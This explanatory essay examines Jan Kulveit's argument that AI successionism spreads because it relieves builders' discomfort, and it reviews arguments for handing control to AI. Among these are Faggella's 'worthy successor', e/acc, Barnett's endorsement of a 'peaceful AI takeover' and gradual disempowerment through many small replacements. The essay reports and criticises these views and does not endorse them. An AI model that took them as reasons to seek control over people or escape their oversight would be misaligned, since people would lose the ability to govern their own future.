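# Jan Kulveit's "The Memetics of AI Successionism": why people may come to accept being replaced by AI

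## What the essay argues

AI successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, succeed humanity, even if humans lose control of the future or die out. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) asked why this view might spread whether or not it is true. His main answer is that it relieves discomfort caused by progress in AI, above all among the people who build it. He published the essay on 28 October on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. The forum's editors later "curated" it, or selected it for readers' attention. The editor who announced the selection thought there was something important in asking how well an idea spreads, but admitted being confused about how to do this.

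Kulveit is an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics from Charles University in Prague. According to MATS's profile *Jan Kulveit*, he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he co-founded ACS, a group that studies systems in which humans and AIs interact. He also worked on epidemic models during the covid pandemic, and this shows in the essay's language, which describes people as "hosts" of ideas who can develop "antibodies" to them.

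### The larger worry behind it

Nine months before the essay, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence over the world without a sudden takeover. In gradual disempowerment, this happens through many small replacements of people by AI in the economy, the state and culture. These systems serve people tolerably well today because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human work and thought, which gives those in charge a reason to look after people. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour needs those citizens, but it would have little incentive to keep them represented if it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead. Each time a cheaper machine replaces a worker or an official, both reasons weaken, even if nobody intends the outcome. Researchers still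 dispute the idea. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, counts it among accounts that assume uninterrupted technological progress.

Kulveit and colleagues include culture alongside the economy and the state because it shapes much of what people want. They use the word broadly, for beliefs, practices, values, art and media. People can complain if an economy drifts away from their wishes, but if culture drifts, their wishes can change with it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first because it is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Until now, ideas have also needed living human carriers, which limited the harm they could do. Kulveit and his co-authors think AI could remove that limit.

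In a later post, *Why you don't believe in Xhosa prophecies*, Kulveit connected successionism to disempowerment. He wrote that disempowerment "will probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why giving the future to AI is right. On this view, successionism would be an early version of that culture.

### Memes, and what succession could mean

The essay's vocabulary goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who proposed in 1976 that culture evolves much as living things do. A meme is an idea, story or practice that people copy from one another and that can change as it spreads. Dawkins's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) repeats, include tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots. A memeplex is a set of memes that spread together, such as a religion or a political ideology. Memetic fitness is how well an idea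 spreads and persists, regardless of whether it is true or good for the people who hold it. Kulveit's favourite illustration, from the later post, is Black Forest cake. Some versions of the recipe spread because they taste better, but since Instagram arrived, others may spread because they photograph well.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, memetics never became well established among researchers, partly because people seldom copy ideas as accurately as genes are copied. Someone who eats a slice of sponge cake and then bakes one may be using a recipe they already knew. This weakens Kulveit's argument less than one might expect, because he only needs ideas to vary, people to pass them on, and some versions to catch on more than others, all of which can happen without exact copying. If many people under the same pressure arrive at similar stories separately, the result is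 much the same, although "spread" is then a slightly misleading word for it.

"Succession" can also refer to two different futures. In control succession, AI systems steer the future instead of humans, though humans may go on living, perhaps very comfortably. In experiential succession, AI systems replace humans as the beings whose experience matters, so a world without people could still count as a good one. A person can accept control succession and be appalled by experiential succession. Kulveit mostly writes of "the replacement of humanity by AI" without separating the two, and the discomforts he describes do not all concern the same future. For example, a person can grieve over becoming irrelevant even in a world where everybody survives.

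### Relief of tension as a reason to believe

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* mentions several reasons why ideas spread. Some ideas improve their holders' lives, some include an instruction to pass them on, as missionary religions do, and some suit the algorithms of social media. Kulveit focuses on another reason, which is that an idea can explain away a tension its holder feels. When a reader objected that he made too much of this, he replied that he did not think most memes spread for this reason. The rule of stopping at a red light, for example, is widespread because it is useful, and parents, the state and road signs all teach it.

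Kulveit uses predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, to explain why tension matters. According to the theory, the brain predicts what the senses will report, rather than waiting for their signals and then assembling a picture from them. It does this using a layered model of the world, with general expectations at the top and fine detail at the bottom. Each layer predicts what the layer below will contain, and when a prediction fails, an error signal travels upward. The brain can then revise the model, act to make the prediction come true, look for different evidence, or discount the signal as unreliable.

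Ideas are part of this model, and a good one reduces error. A belief about which clouds bring rain helps a person predict the weather, and knowing where to hit a rock helps them get the result they expect. But error can also arise inside the model, when two parts of it disagree. When a reader asked how that works, Kulveit described a middle layer, L, and two higher-level models that make contradictory predictions about its content. Unless the brain can drop one of those models, at least one prediction will be wrong whatever L contains, and the error will persist however the outside world behaves.

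Kulveit identifies this internal conflict with cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger introduced in 1957 as the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against a belief. In *A Theory of Predictive Dissonance*, Kaaronen (2018) argued that dissonance fits with predictive processing. He gave the example of a picnicker who expects sun and feels raindrops. Changing "it is sunny" to "it is raining" causes her little discomfort. She is more likely to feel it when "it is raining" conflicts with "I dislike and avoid rain". Kaaronen generally attributes dissonance to prediction errors that keep recurring at high levels of the model, near a person's sense of who they are. His article compares theories and reports no experiment. Kulveit calls the link "fairly mainstream", while Kaaronen, writing seven years earlier, knew of hardly any previous attempt to make it.

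The LessWrong editor who curated the essay questioned this point, because people want to be the heroes of their own stories, so the clash seems to be between a prediction and a desire. Predictive processing offers a possible answer, since it treats much of what people do as fulfilling predictions about themselves. "I am a good person" would then be a prediction about one's own conduct. A reader who finds that strained can drop the brain theory, because the rest of the argument needs only Festinger's simpler claim that people dislike inconsistency and try to reduce it.

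### Five tensions

Kulveit finds five sources of tension around AI. He calls the one closest to the industry the builder's dilemma. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument for risk, which is that if minds far more powerful than ours come to exist, it is hard to see why humans would stay in control or why the future would reflect human values by default. They build such minds anyway, which is hard to reconcile with seeing themselves as fundamentally good, as almost everyone does.

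People can feel sad about becoming obsolete even if AI benefits everyone, because they value their agency, their relevance and their intellectual and creative achievements, and AI that does everything better would undermine all of these. Kulveit describes this sadness as a kind of grief in advance. People also dread catastrophe, and a future with nothing of value is so painful to contemplate that they have a strong motive to think it unlikely or to describe it as something else.

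The remaining two have less to do with fear of AI itself. People like to be on the winning side, so when a development looks inevitable they feel pressure to embrace it, and anyone who resists risks ending up on the wrong side of history. People have also learned over several centuries that technology generally makes life better. Equating progress with good has served them well, but to accept the argument for AI risk they have to suspend that habit for perhaps the largest technological change of all.

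Kulveit expects the combined pressure from the five tensions to rise as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) comes nearer, and to be strongest among those socially close to the developers. One commenter objected that only a small group of people both work in AI and accept that it is dangerous, so the essay overstated how common susceptibility is. Another replied that this was only one of the five tensions, and would bet that together they affect more than a minority of the population. The reply is partly fair, since people can feel obsolete without working at an AI company. But the essay doesn't measure any of the five tensions, and its argument relies heavily on the builder's dilemma.

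Kulveit argues that to relieve these tensions, a story must let its believers conclude that they are heroes for working on AI, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. He says successionism is only one way to reach these conclusions, and a less common one. He quotes three popular justifications that partly serve the same purpose: that "it's better if the good guys develop AGI", that one has to be close to the work to make it safer, and that the risk is not so high.

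### An engineer's options

The entries below are invented examples that apply Kulveit's tensions to the stories he names. They involve an imaginary engineer at an AI company who believes there is a real chance that AI will end in disaster.

| Tension | "Better if the good guys build it" | "Safety needs people on the inside" | "The risk is not that high" | Successionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's dilemma | Building keeps worse people from getting there first | The job is a means of protecting others | The work endangers nobody much | Building a worthy successor is a noble act |
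| Sadness at becoming obsolete | No help | No help | No help | What humans lose, greater minds carry on |
| Dread of catastrophe | Better odds | Slightly better odds | Largely gone | The feared event is no longer a catastrophe |
| Wrong side of history | The right people win | The engineer is at least present | There is little to resist | The engineer sides with what comes next |
| Progress equals good | True in the right hands | True with enough care | True | True without exception |

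The popular stories deal well with the builder's dilemma but poorly with obsolescence. Even a careful company with excellent motives would, if it succeeded, produce something that outdoes the engineer at everything. Successionism has an entry in every row, which partly explains why Kulveit thinks it could be fit. But it also requires the engineer to believe that the end of human control, and possibly of human life, is acceptable. Most people could not easily believe this about their parents, friends or children, so successionism creates a new and probably large source of dissonance that the table leaves out. Kulveit does not say why successionism is less common than its rivals, but this seems a likely reason.

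The engineer could also resign. Festinger thought the simplest way to resolve dissonance was to change one's behaviour, as when a smoker who knows that smoking is harmful quits. But resigning would settle only the builder's dilemma. The engineer would lose a good salary and still face the other tensions. Smokers who keep smoking tend to look for reassuring articles or tell themselves that driving is dangerous too, and an engineer who stays can find comfort in the same ways.

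A formula that Kaaronen takes from early dissonance research shows how such comforts can reduce dissonance without refuting the thought that causes it. The strength of the dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is the sum of the conflicting thoughts and C is the sum of the supporting ones. If the engineer has one troubling thought and one supporting thought of equal weight, the ratio is 1/2. With three more supporting thoughts of the same weight (the company is careful, a rival would be worse, history is moving this way), it falls to 1/5.

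### From one mind to many

Kulveit explains how ideologies form by treating cultural evolution as a search that a whole population carries out without meaning to. People recombine ideas they already know and try out the results on one another. Most combinations fail, but occasionally one fits a discomfort that many people share, and it spreads. Propagandists sometimes design such combinations on purpose, but Kulveit thinks this is rarer. He expects successionism to form in this way from old ideas, such as contempt for human failings or the thought that AIs are humanity's children. He is confident that some ideology will emerge to relieve the dissonance where it is strong enough, though which one remains open. The essay does not say how strong the dissonance must be, so it would be hard to show that this claim is wrong.

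A small calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from the essay, shows how much a modest advantage in retelling can do. Suppose 1% of a community hold a belief and the other 99% hold its rival. In each round of conversation the number of people who hold the belief grows by a factor of 1.2, because it is a relief to hear and pleasant to repeat. For the rival the factor is 1.05. After ten rounds the first group has grown by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19, and the second by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. The belief's share of the community is then

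(0.01 × 6.19) / (0.01 × 6.19 + 0.99 × 1.63) ≈ 0.037,

or about 3.7%. After twenty rounds it is nearly 13%, and in the thirty-fifth it passes one half. Real rates of retelling would not stay fixed for so long, since opponents answer back and the most receptive listeners come first.

The truth of a belief is not one of the factors that determine how well it spreads, and can matter only by changing those factors. For example, people recommend beliefs about rain clouds to each other because those beliefs work. Beliefs about whether a civilisation of machines would be worth having are not tested this way, at least not in time to help.

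### Truth set aside

Kulveit says early on that he will examine only why successionist ideologies may spread, not whether their claims are true. Later he says he believes they are "both false and dangerous" and give moral cover to what people would otherwise recognise as evil. He gives his reasons in a short appendix. One commenter felt that this verdict was in tension with the promise to leave truth aside, and suggested that many successionists had reached their view by thinking hard about value and consciousness.

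Kulveit can explain why successionism is popular and also think it false, but his explanation is not evidence that it is false, since true beliefs can also bring relief. His reply to the commenter is more informative than the essay on this point. He wrote that successionism interests him because the usual explanations for an idea's spread do not seem to apply. In his view, it doesn't help anyone predict events, handle the physical world or coordinate with others, and several of its ingredients are too common or too unattractive to account for its success. The remaining possibility is that people find the arguments good. He rejects this because questions about the nature of morality, what has value and the distant future are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses.

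The case for relief of tension as the main explanation depends on this judgement that the arguments are weak. Someone who finds them strong has a simpler explanation, which is that people believe the arguments because they are persuasive.

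## Five writings the essay draws on

Kulveit has a low opinion of the arguments for successionism, which readers can check against the writings he quotes. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he sorts the old ideas that successionism could reuse into four kinds. Some devalue humanity by emphasizing its cruelty, irrationality or guilt towards other animals. Some raise the status of AI, for example by extending the case against racism and speciesism to digital minds. Some present human obsolescence as destiny. Others, which Kulveit traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists, celebrate power and the strong replacing the weak.

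Kulveit quotes a few lines from each source and comments only briefly. Some support his argument better than others. One of the five below argues only for replacing human labour, and another promises that humans will stay in charge.

### Machines as children

The oldest material comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published *Mind Children* in 1988. In the passage Kulveit quotes, Moravec is less alarmed than many people about future machines because he considers them humanity's progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), also compares AI to children, but uses the comparison to argue against control. He says that parents guide and teach their children, but the children grow into their own beings, as AI will.

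Comparing AIs to children relieves two of Kulveit's tensions. Parents expect their children to outlive them, so obsolescence becomes an ordinary part of life, and a developer who might have felt reckless can feel like a parent. But a mother can stop supervising her grown daughter without giving her the house, let alone agreeing to die so that her daughter can have it. Sutton's remark supports giving AIs freedom. Arguing for control succession requires a further premise, and arguing for a world without people requires another.

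Moravec also wrote decades before companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), when hardly anyone could have felt the builder's dilemma. The dilemma might explain why his idea is popular again, but not why he had it. Kulveit can accept this, but then his theory is about which old ideas people pick up. Testing it would require evidence of how popular Moravec's idea was in, say, 1995, 2015 and 2025, which the essay doesn't provide.

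Kulveit answers the metaphor by saying that most people want their actual children to inherit the future. The main ways to bring about succession against that wish are force and trickery, and he thinks people alive today have no right to decide on extinction for everyone who might live later. A commenter who favours a union of humans and AI found this too strong, because successionism can still preserve humanity. Control succession can do so, but the children would not control the future they inherit.

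*Why I am not a successionist*, another LessWrong post, concedes that defining moral value to require biological humans would be hard to justify. It opposes succession out of a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for relatives over strangers with similar traits. Someone who reasons this way can accept that AIs matter morally and still oppose being replaced by them. The argument is unlikely to persuade someone who, like Moravec, already sees the machines as family.

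### The will of the universe

In May 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the Twitter name Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for speeding up technological progress. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* welcomed the movement as a corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

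They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). On this view, life replicates because more organisms use up energy faster, intelligence helps life find resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that does this for a whole civilisation. They conclude that people should help the process along. The process does not depend on what intelligence is made of, so e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness must move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

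The word "exponentially" comes from a real result in physics, Crooks's fluctuation theorem, which compares a process with the same process run backwards. If the forward process produces an amount of entropy S, in suitable units, it is about e^S times as likely as its reversal. For S = 10 this is roughly 22,000, and for everyday objects S is vastly larger, which is why broken eggs do not reassemble themselves. But Jezos and bayeslord need to rank different futures, such as one full of machines and one full of people, by the entropy each would produce, and the theorem does not provide such a ranking, nor do they derive one.

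Even a correct ranking would only show which future is likely. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that supporters answer this sort of objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe, which doesn't address whether the future would be good.

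Kulveit has a good case here, because the notes openly accept non-human successors, put their readers on the winning side and present building AI as a service to the cosmos. But they do not welcome every kind of successor. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* pointed out that Jezos does not expect AI to kill everyone, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The notes also dismiss the worry about "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, by claiming without evidence that conscious ones would outcompete them. Kulveit replies that people understand consciousness and value so poorly that replacing humanity could destroy, perhaps permanently, things nobody yet understands.

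Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* explains e/acc more simply, as a thin philosophical veneer on the technology industry's usual impulses. An executive who only wants profit might find the philosophy useful in public, while Kulveit's engineer would need it in private too. Readers cannot tell from published notes which kind of person is using them.

### Automation that nobody can stop

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people have little choice about which technologies they develop. They wrote it for the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They say that inventions depend on earlier inventions and tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha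 Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached the Aztecs, he found irrigation, taxation and standing armies.

They explain the apparent exceptions by how much people give up when they forgo a technology. Countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to bring an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. AI that assists workers will lose to AI that replaces them, because a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without people.

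Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies arrive first. The history of the telephone suggests that somebody would have invented it around 1876, but it is little evidence of whether a society can hold back a dangerous invention for twenty years. Barnett and colleagues allow that delay may be possible, and twenty years could matter a great deal if safety research needs time.

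The essay works well as a remedy for the builder's dilemma. If others would build the same thing anyway, an engineer who joins in does little extra harm, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. But it calls only the end of human labour inevitable, and never suggests that AIs should inherit the world. The benefits it promises, such as longer lives, less pain and greater capacity for joy, all go to humans.

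Barnett went further in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, where he endorsed control succession. He wrote that a peaceful AI takeover, in which AIs gain legal rights and people hire them to run society, would be good. Another participant believed that the three had held similar views well before they started Mechanize, which would be evidence against the builder's dilemma as the source of those views. A critic replied to Barnett that he had described a similar scenario as very bad two years earlier. Barnett answered that he had failed to distinguish violent from voluntary loss of power, and that his views had changed less than it seemed. Outsiders can hardly tell whether this answer is a clarification or a rationalisation, and if Kulveit is right, Barnett may not be able to either.

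Kulveit counters that claims to understand the arc of history deserve immediate suspicion, because every genocidal ideology has made them. This is a reason for care, but it does not rebut the evidence about aluminium and telephones. The commenter who favours union accused Kulveit of doing the same thing by claiming to understand successionist arguments. The accusation is partly fair, since Kulveit is sure that some ideology will arise to relieve the tension.

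### Masters of technology

Kulveit's example of the celebration of power is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen. Paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place", Andreessen (2023) writes that beauty exists only in struggle and that technology must be a violent assault on the unknown. His source is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's Futurist manifesto of 1909, which said this assault must come from poetry. Marinetti later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, and Andreessen lists him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with Nietzsche and Beff Jezos. Kulveit thinks popular culture has made fascists into such cartoonish villains that people no longer recognise fascist ideas in modern language.

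The borrowing is clear, but it is poor evidence of successionism. In the paraphrase, the unknown has to bow "before man", and Andreessen declares in the next lines that people will always be the masters of technology. He also writes that all the machines "work for us", and that the population could easily reach 50 billion. He expects free markets to guarantee high employment at any level of technology, because even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, expect machines to take virtually every job. Andreessen also disagrees with them about inevitability, since he approvingly quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open.

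Andreessen's manifesto eases several of the tensions without proposing that AI replace humans. He treats "existential risk" as one of the names of a long campaign to demoralise society, which gives readers a reason to dismiss their dread. He also says that deaths that faster AI development could have prevented are a form of murder, which casts AI builders as rescuers and leaves those who urge caution to justify themselves.

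It could still contribute to successionism. A person who admires strength above all has reason to side with humans only while humans are the strongest, and could later side with AIs for the same reason. Andreessen shows no sign of doing so, and Kulveit does not name anyone who reached successionism this way.

### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcaster who founded the AI research firm Emerj, comes closest to the ideology Kulveit describes. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes his definition of a "worthy successor", which would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". According to a press report excerpted on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, Faggella thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence that people would gladly have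 steer the future of life instead of humanity.

Faggella told Sutner's podcast that humanity would probably "fade out" not long after AGI arrives. He doubts that people will have much control over this, but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out" and pass the torch of life to an intelligence that could populate galaxies. These remarks contain all four kinds of raw material. In posts that Kulveit quotes, Faggella says it would be a bad ending for life on Earth if it stayed with "dumb apes forever", and imagines a successor as far above humans as humans are above rodents. His story presents the feared catastrophe as a farewell and gives the people who build the successor a part in cosmic history.

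The reasoning assumes, with the word "subsequently", that moral value follows from capability. But a system could be extremely capable and feel nothing, and few people think a clever adult matters more than a small child. Faggella does require a successor to be worthy, though, and he asks whether the fading out will be friendly or bad.

Kulveit objects that such arguments defend a modest claim and then benefit from a bold one. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and even be desirable, and the bold one is that the succession likely to happen if nobody prevents it is good. Faggella is open to this objection because he describes an ideal successor but expects people to have little say over the real one. Forethought, a research group, makes a more careful case for handing decisions to AIs that would revise their values through philosophical reflection, and considers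 whether this would disenfranchise people or lead to values they find alien. Its case does not support accepting whatever successor a commercial race produces.

Kulveit's own alternative is to wait. He writes that individuals could become much smarter and wiser, and that humanity as a whole is even further from its limits. If that improved humanity chose a handover after reflection, it would be nothing like a "handover to moloch", one brought about by competition nobody chose.

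One commenter thought this conceded too much, because successionists will reply that they too are only talking about a later time, and because most people would not want their descendants to dwindle even if human intelligence had reached its limit. The commenter who favours union liked the idea but thought it unrealistic, because human biology improves far more slowly than AI, and wars have continued despite the founding of the United Nations in 1945. Waiting would therefore require slowing AI down, and Kulveit does not explain how to do that in his counter-argument.

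Another commenter, who does not work in AI, argued that humans will eventually discover easy ways to destroy themselves, with or without AI. A powerful AI would at least be good at preserving itself, and might preserve people too. Whether this is a reason to build one depends on the value of a future with only AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose a future with humans is worth 1, a future with only AI is worth v, and an empty one is worth 0. Suppose also that humanity has a 50% chance of surviving without powerful AI, and that if powerful AI is built, it is certain to survive but has only a 20% chance of keeping humans alive. Building it is then worth 0.2 + 0.8v and not building it is worth 0.5, so building it is better only if v is above 0.375. On these numbers, someone who thinks a world of machines would be worth nothing should not build powerful AI. The argument therefore assumes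 much of what successionists need to prove, which is that such a world would have considerable value.

### San Francisco and moral abstraction

Rudolf Laine (2026), who writes the blog No Set Gauge, builds on Kulveit but looks for the sources of successionism in culture. He begins with San Francisco, where the driverless cars and the scenery are impressive but human life can look broken, with people in distress on the streets and an incapable local government. He also points to a wider habit of trusting procedures over personal judgement, as seen in medical review boards and strict procurement rules. People who have learned to feel safe only when they follow a process may be glad to let a machine decide and take the responsibility.

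Laine thinks the deepest source of successionism is a reverence for mathematics, which he admits to sharing. A gifted child discovers in mathematics a world purer than the ordinary one, and learns that years of discipline there bring real power over matter. The child may come to expect that everything good has a perfect form in that world too. Laine traces successionist ethics to moral abstraction. Reformers extended concern to women, other races and animals by looking past who was suffering, and successionists go further by looking past humanity altogether.

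Laine's reading explains Moravec better than Kulveit's does, because people can revere mathematics without feeling guilty about AI. The two readings also predict different outcomes if AI progress stalled, since the pressure Kulveit describes should fall while Laine's causes would remain. San Francisco explains less than Laine suggests, because Moravec worked in Pittsburgh and Sutton in Alberta, and Laine does not compare the city with anywhere else.

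Most of the objections on LessWrong were to Laine's case against successionism, not his history of it. He imagines a "forest successionist" who wants to replace real woods with plastic plants that have more of every listed quality. One commenter answered that plastic would obviously make a forest worse, and described a better forest with enormous climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no biting insects. Another thought Laine had misread Faggella, and that Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, without presupposing that AIs will take over. Laine also recommends a kind of territoriality, where people defend their own place in the world without having to justify it in objective terms. The first commenter noted that AI companies, and eventually AIs, could claim the same right.

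A third commenter felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, because neither would be "us". This view is hard for Laine to answer because he asks people to consult what they actually value, which this commenter had done.

### Who the label leaves out

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism" hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over from our species but want to be those posthumans, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. This group rejects AI successionism because its successors would be unrelated newcomers. Torres's examples include OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written that digital human minds might help humanity transcend its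 physical limits.

Torres calls this outlook "pro-extinctionist", which goes beyond the evidence. They acknowledge that Amodei would probably never say that biological humans should die out, and that some people want humans and posthumans to coexist. But they argue that coexistence would not last, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources. That prediction may be right, but failing to foresee an outcome doesn't mean that someone wants it.

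The point about the label is stronger, and some of Kulveit's own sources illustrate it. Moravec describes his machines as "ourselves in more potent form", and Jezos wants consciousness to move into new bodies, so neither simply welcomes replacement by beings unconnected to us. Merging with AI might even relieve the tensions Kulveit describes better than successionism does, because people who expect to become the superior beings need not grieve over becoming obsolete and can hope their children will join them.

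## Does discomfort explain who accepts replacement?

Kulveit claims in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the pressure is strongest close to AI development, both in time and in social circle. If so, acceptance of replacement should be common inside AI companies, less common among people who merely know their staff, and rare among the public. It should also rise as AGI comes nearer. Researchers could check this by counting how many people accept replacement, since manifestos show only which ideas are in circulation.

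### San Francisco and the public

Most of the evidence about developers comes from conversations. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo, a scientist and writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, reported that many people there see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Her impression was that few welcomed human extinction, though she had overheard people say it would be acceptable if something better replaced us. Faggella's 2025 symposium on worthy successors drew AI researchers in San Francisco, but people attend such events out of curiosity as well as conviction.

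The view Teslo met most often is called handoverism. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) explains how the essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes it from successionism. Successionists, in Alexander's sense, want AI to rule even if it overrides human interests, and almost nobody in AI safety agrees with them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think AIs with the right goals might serve those interests best if they were in charge. People would choose this form of control succession for their own benefit, so evidence that it is popular is a poor measure of how many would accept a world without humans.

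Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. This appears to be an impression from her conversations. People have also started to describe the figure differently as they repeat it. Parekh gives it as the share who hold "some version" of the view, in a passage that covers people who are merely resigned to handover, while Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, gives it as the share who support handover.

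The figures for the public are more reliable. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults. The poll asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Of the respondents, 68% want humans to make all major decisions, 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% oppose legal rights for AI. Only 20% welcome a world without work.

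These figures run in the direction Kulveit expects, but they come from different questions. The people Teslo met tend to assume that superintelligence is coming and weigh handover against extinction. Those polled could prefer that nobody build it, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Some of the gap may come from different beliefs about what anyone can still prevent. Kulveit could answer that "nobody can stop it" is one of the comforting stories, but it might also be a developer's honest assessment of the competition.

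Self-selection could also make acceptance more common inside AI companies. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 qualified engineers accept handover. If 20% of those 100 join AI companies, but only 5% of the other 900 do, the companies gain 20 engineers who accept it and 45 who don't. Acceptance among these recruits is then about 31%, three times the rate among all 1,000 engineers, although nobody has changed their mind or needed any comfort. To distinguish this from Kulveit's explanation, researchers would have to question the same people before they joined a company and again some years later.

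Success may also select for people who embrace AI. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who thinks that betting on the future of machines has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades. He writes that organisations end up giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals. If he is right, people who embrace AI would gain influence even if doing so made them miserable.

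The evidence that people's views change over time is even weaker. "Handoverism" reached a wide audience in November 2026, when a post about it by the investor Bill Gurley drew 136,000 views, but people can pay attention to a new word without changing their beliefs. Elon Musk is the best single case. According to Teslo, he first became interested in AI as a way to fight the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk now builds AI himself, and calls the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.) Kulveit would predict this shift. However, Page held his view years earlier, when AGI looked far off.

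### The dispute over handover at Anthropic

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that people at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, commonly think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Executives at rival companies were already criticising such ideas. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) mentions warnings by Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

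Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should be accountable to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, as Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). The Straits Times pointed out that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

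Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Parekh classes Amodei himself as ambiguous, partly because Amodei once named the Culture, a fictional civilisation run by benevolent machine minds, as the closest picture of a good future. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, also cites an old company slide, made public in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

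Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, sides with Amodei here. He found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a contradiction was a 2023 slide, which he doubts the company fully approved. He also called the Axios framing uncharitable, because anyone who lets an AI write code already leaves some decisions to it.

These statements are weak evidence of what people privately believe. Amodei's competitors gain if the public thinks Anthropic wants machines to rule. Anthropic had listed its shares about a week earlier, and its chief executive could hardly endorse a future that most Americans reject. An idea that comforts staff can hurt a company's public image, so the idea of handover might spread inside a company while its leaders publicly reject it. Outsiders would learn more from an anonymous survey than from further interviews.

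The denials also don't resolve Kulveit's larger worry, because people could lose control through many small replacements even if nobody favours handover. Mowshowitz argues that most AI leaders know handover is unwanted but have no better plan, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the details. He knows of only one better alternative, which is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, vague talk of democratic control lets developers keep building while they disapprove of the likely result. Such talk would relieve the builder's dilemma much as successionism does, while being more socially acceptable.

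### Resigned, not heroic

Teslo's account opens with a developer whose view contains little of the hero's story that Kulveit expects. Teslo thought he sounded resigned. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence exists, and it would still be much better than everyone dying.

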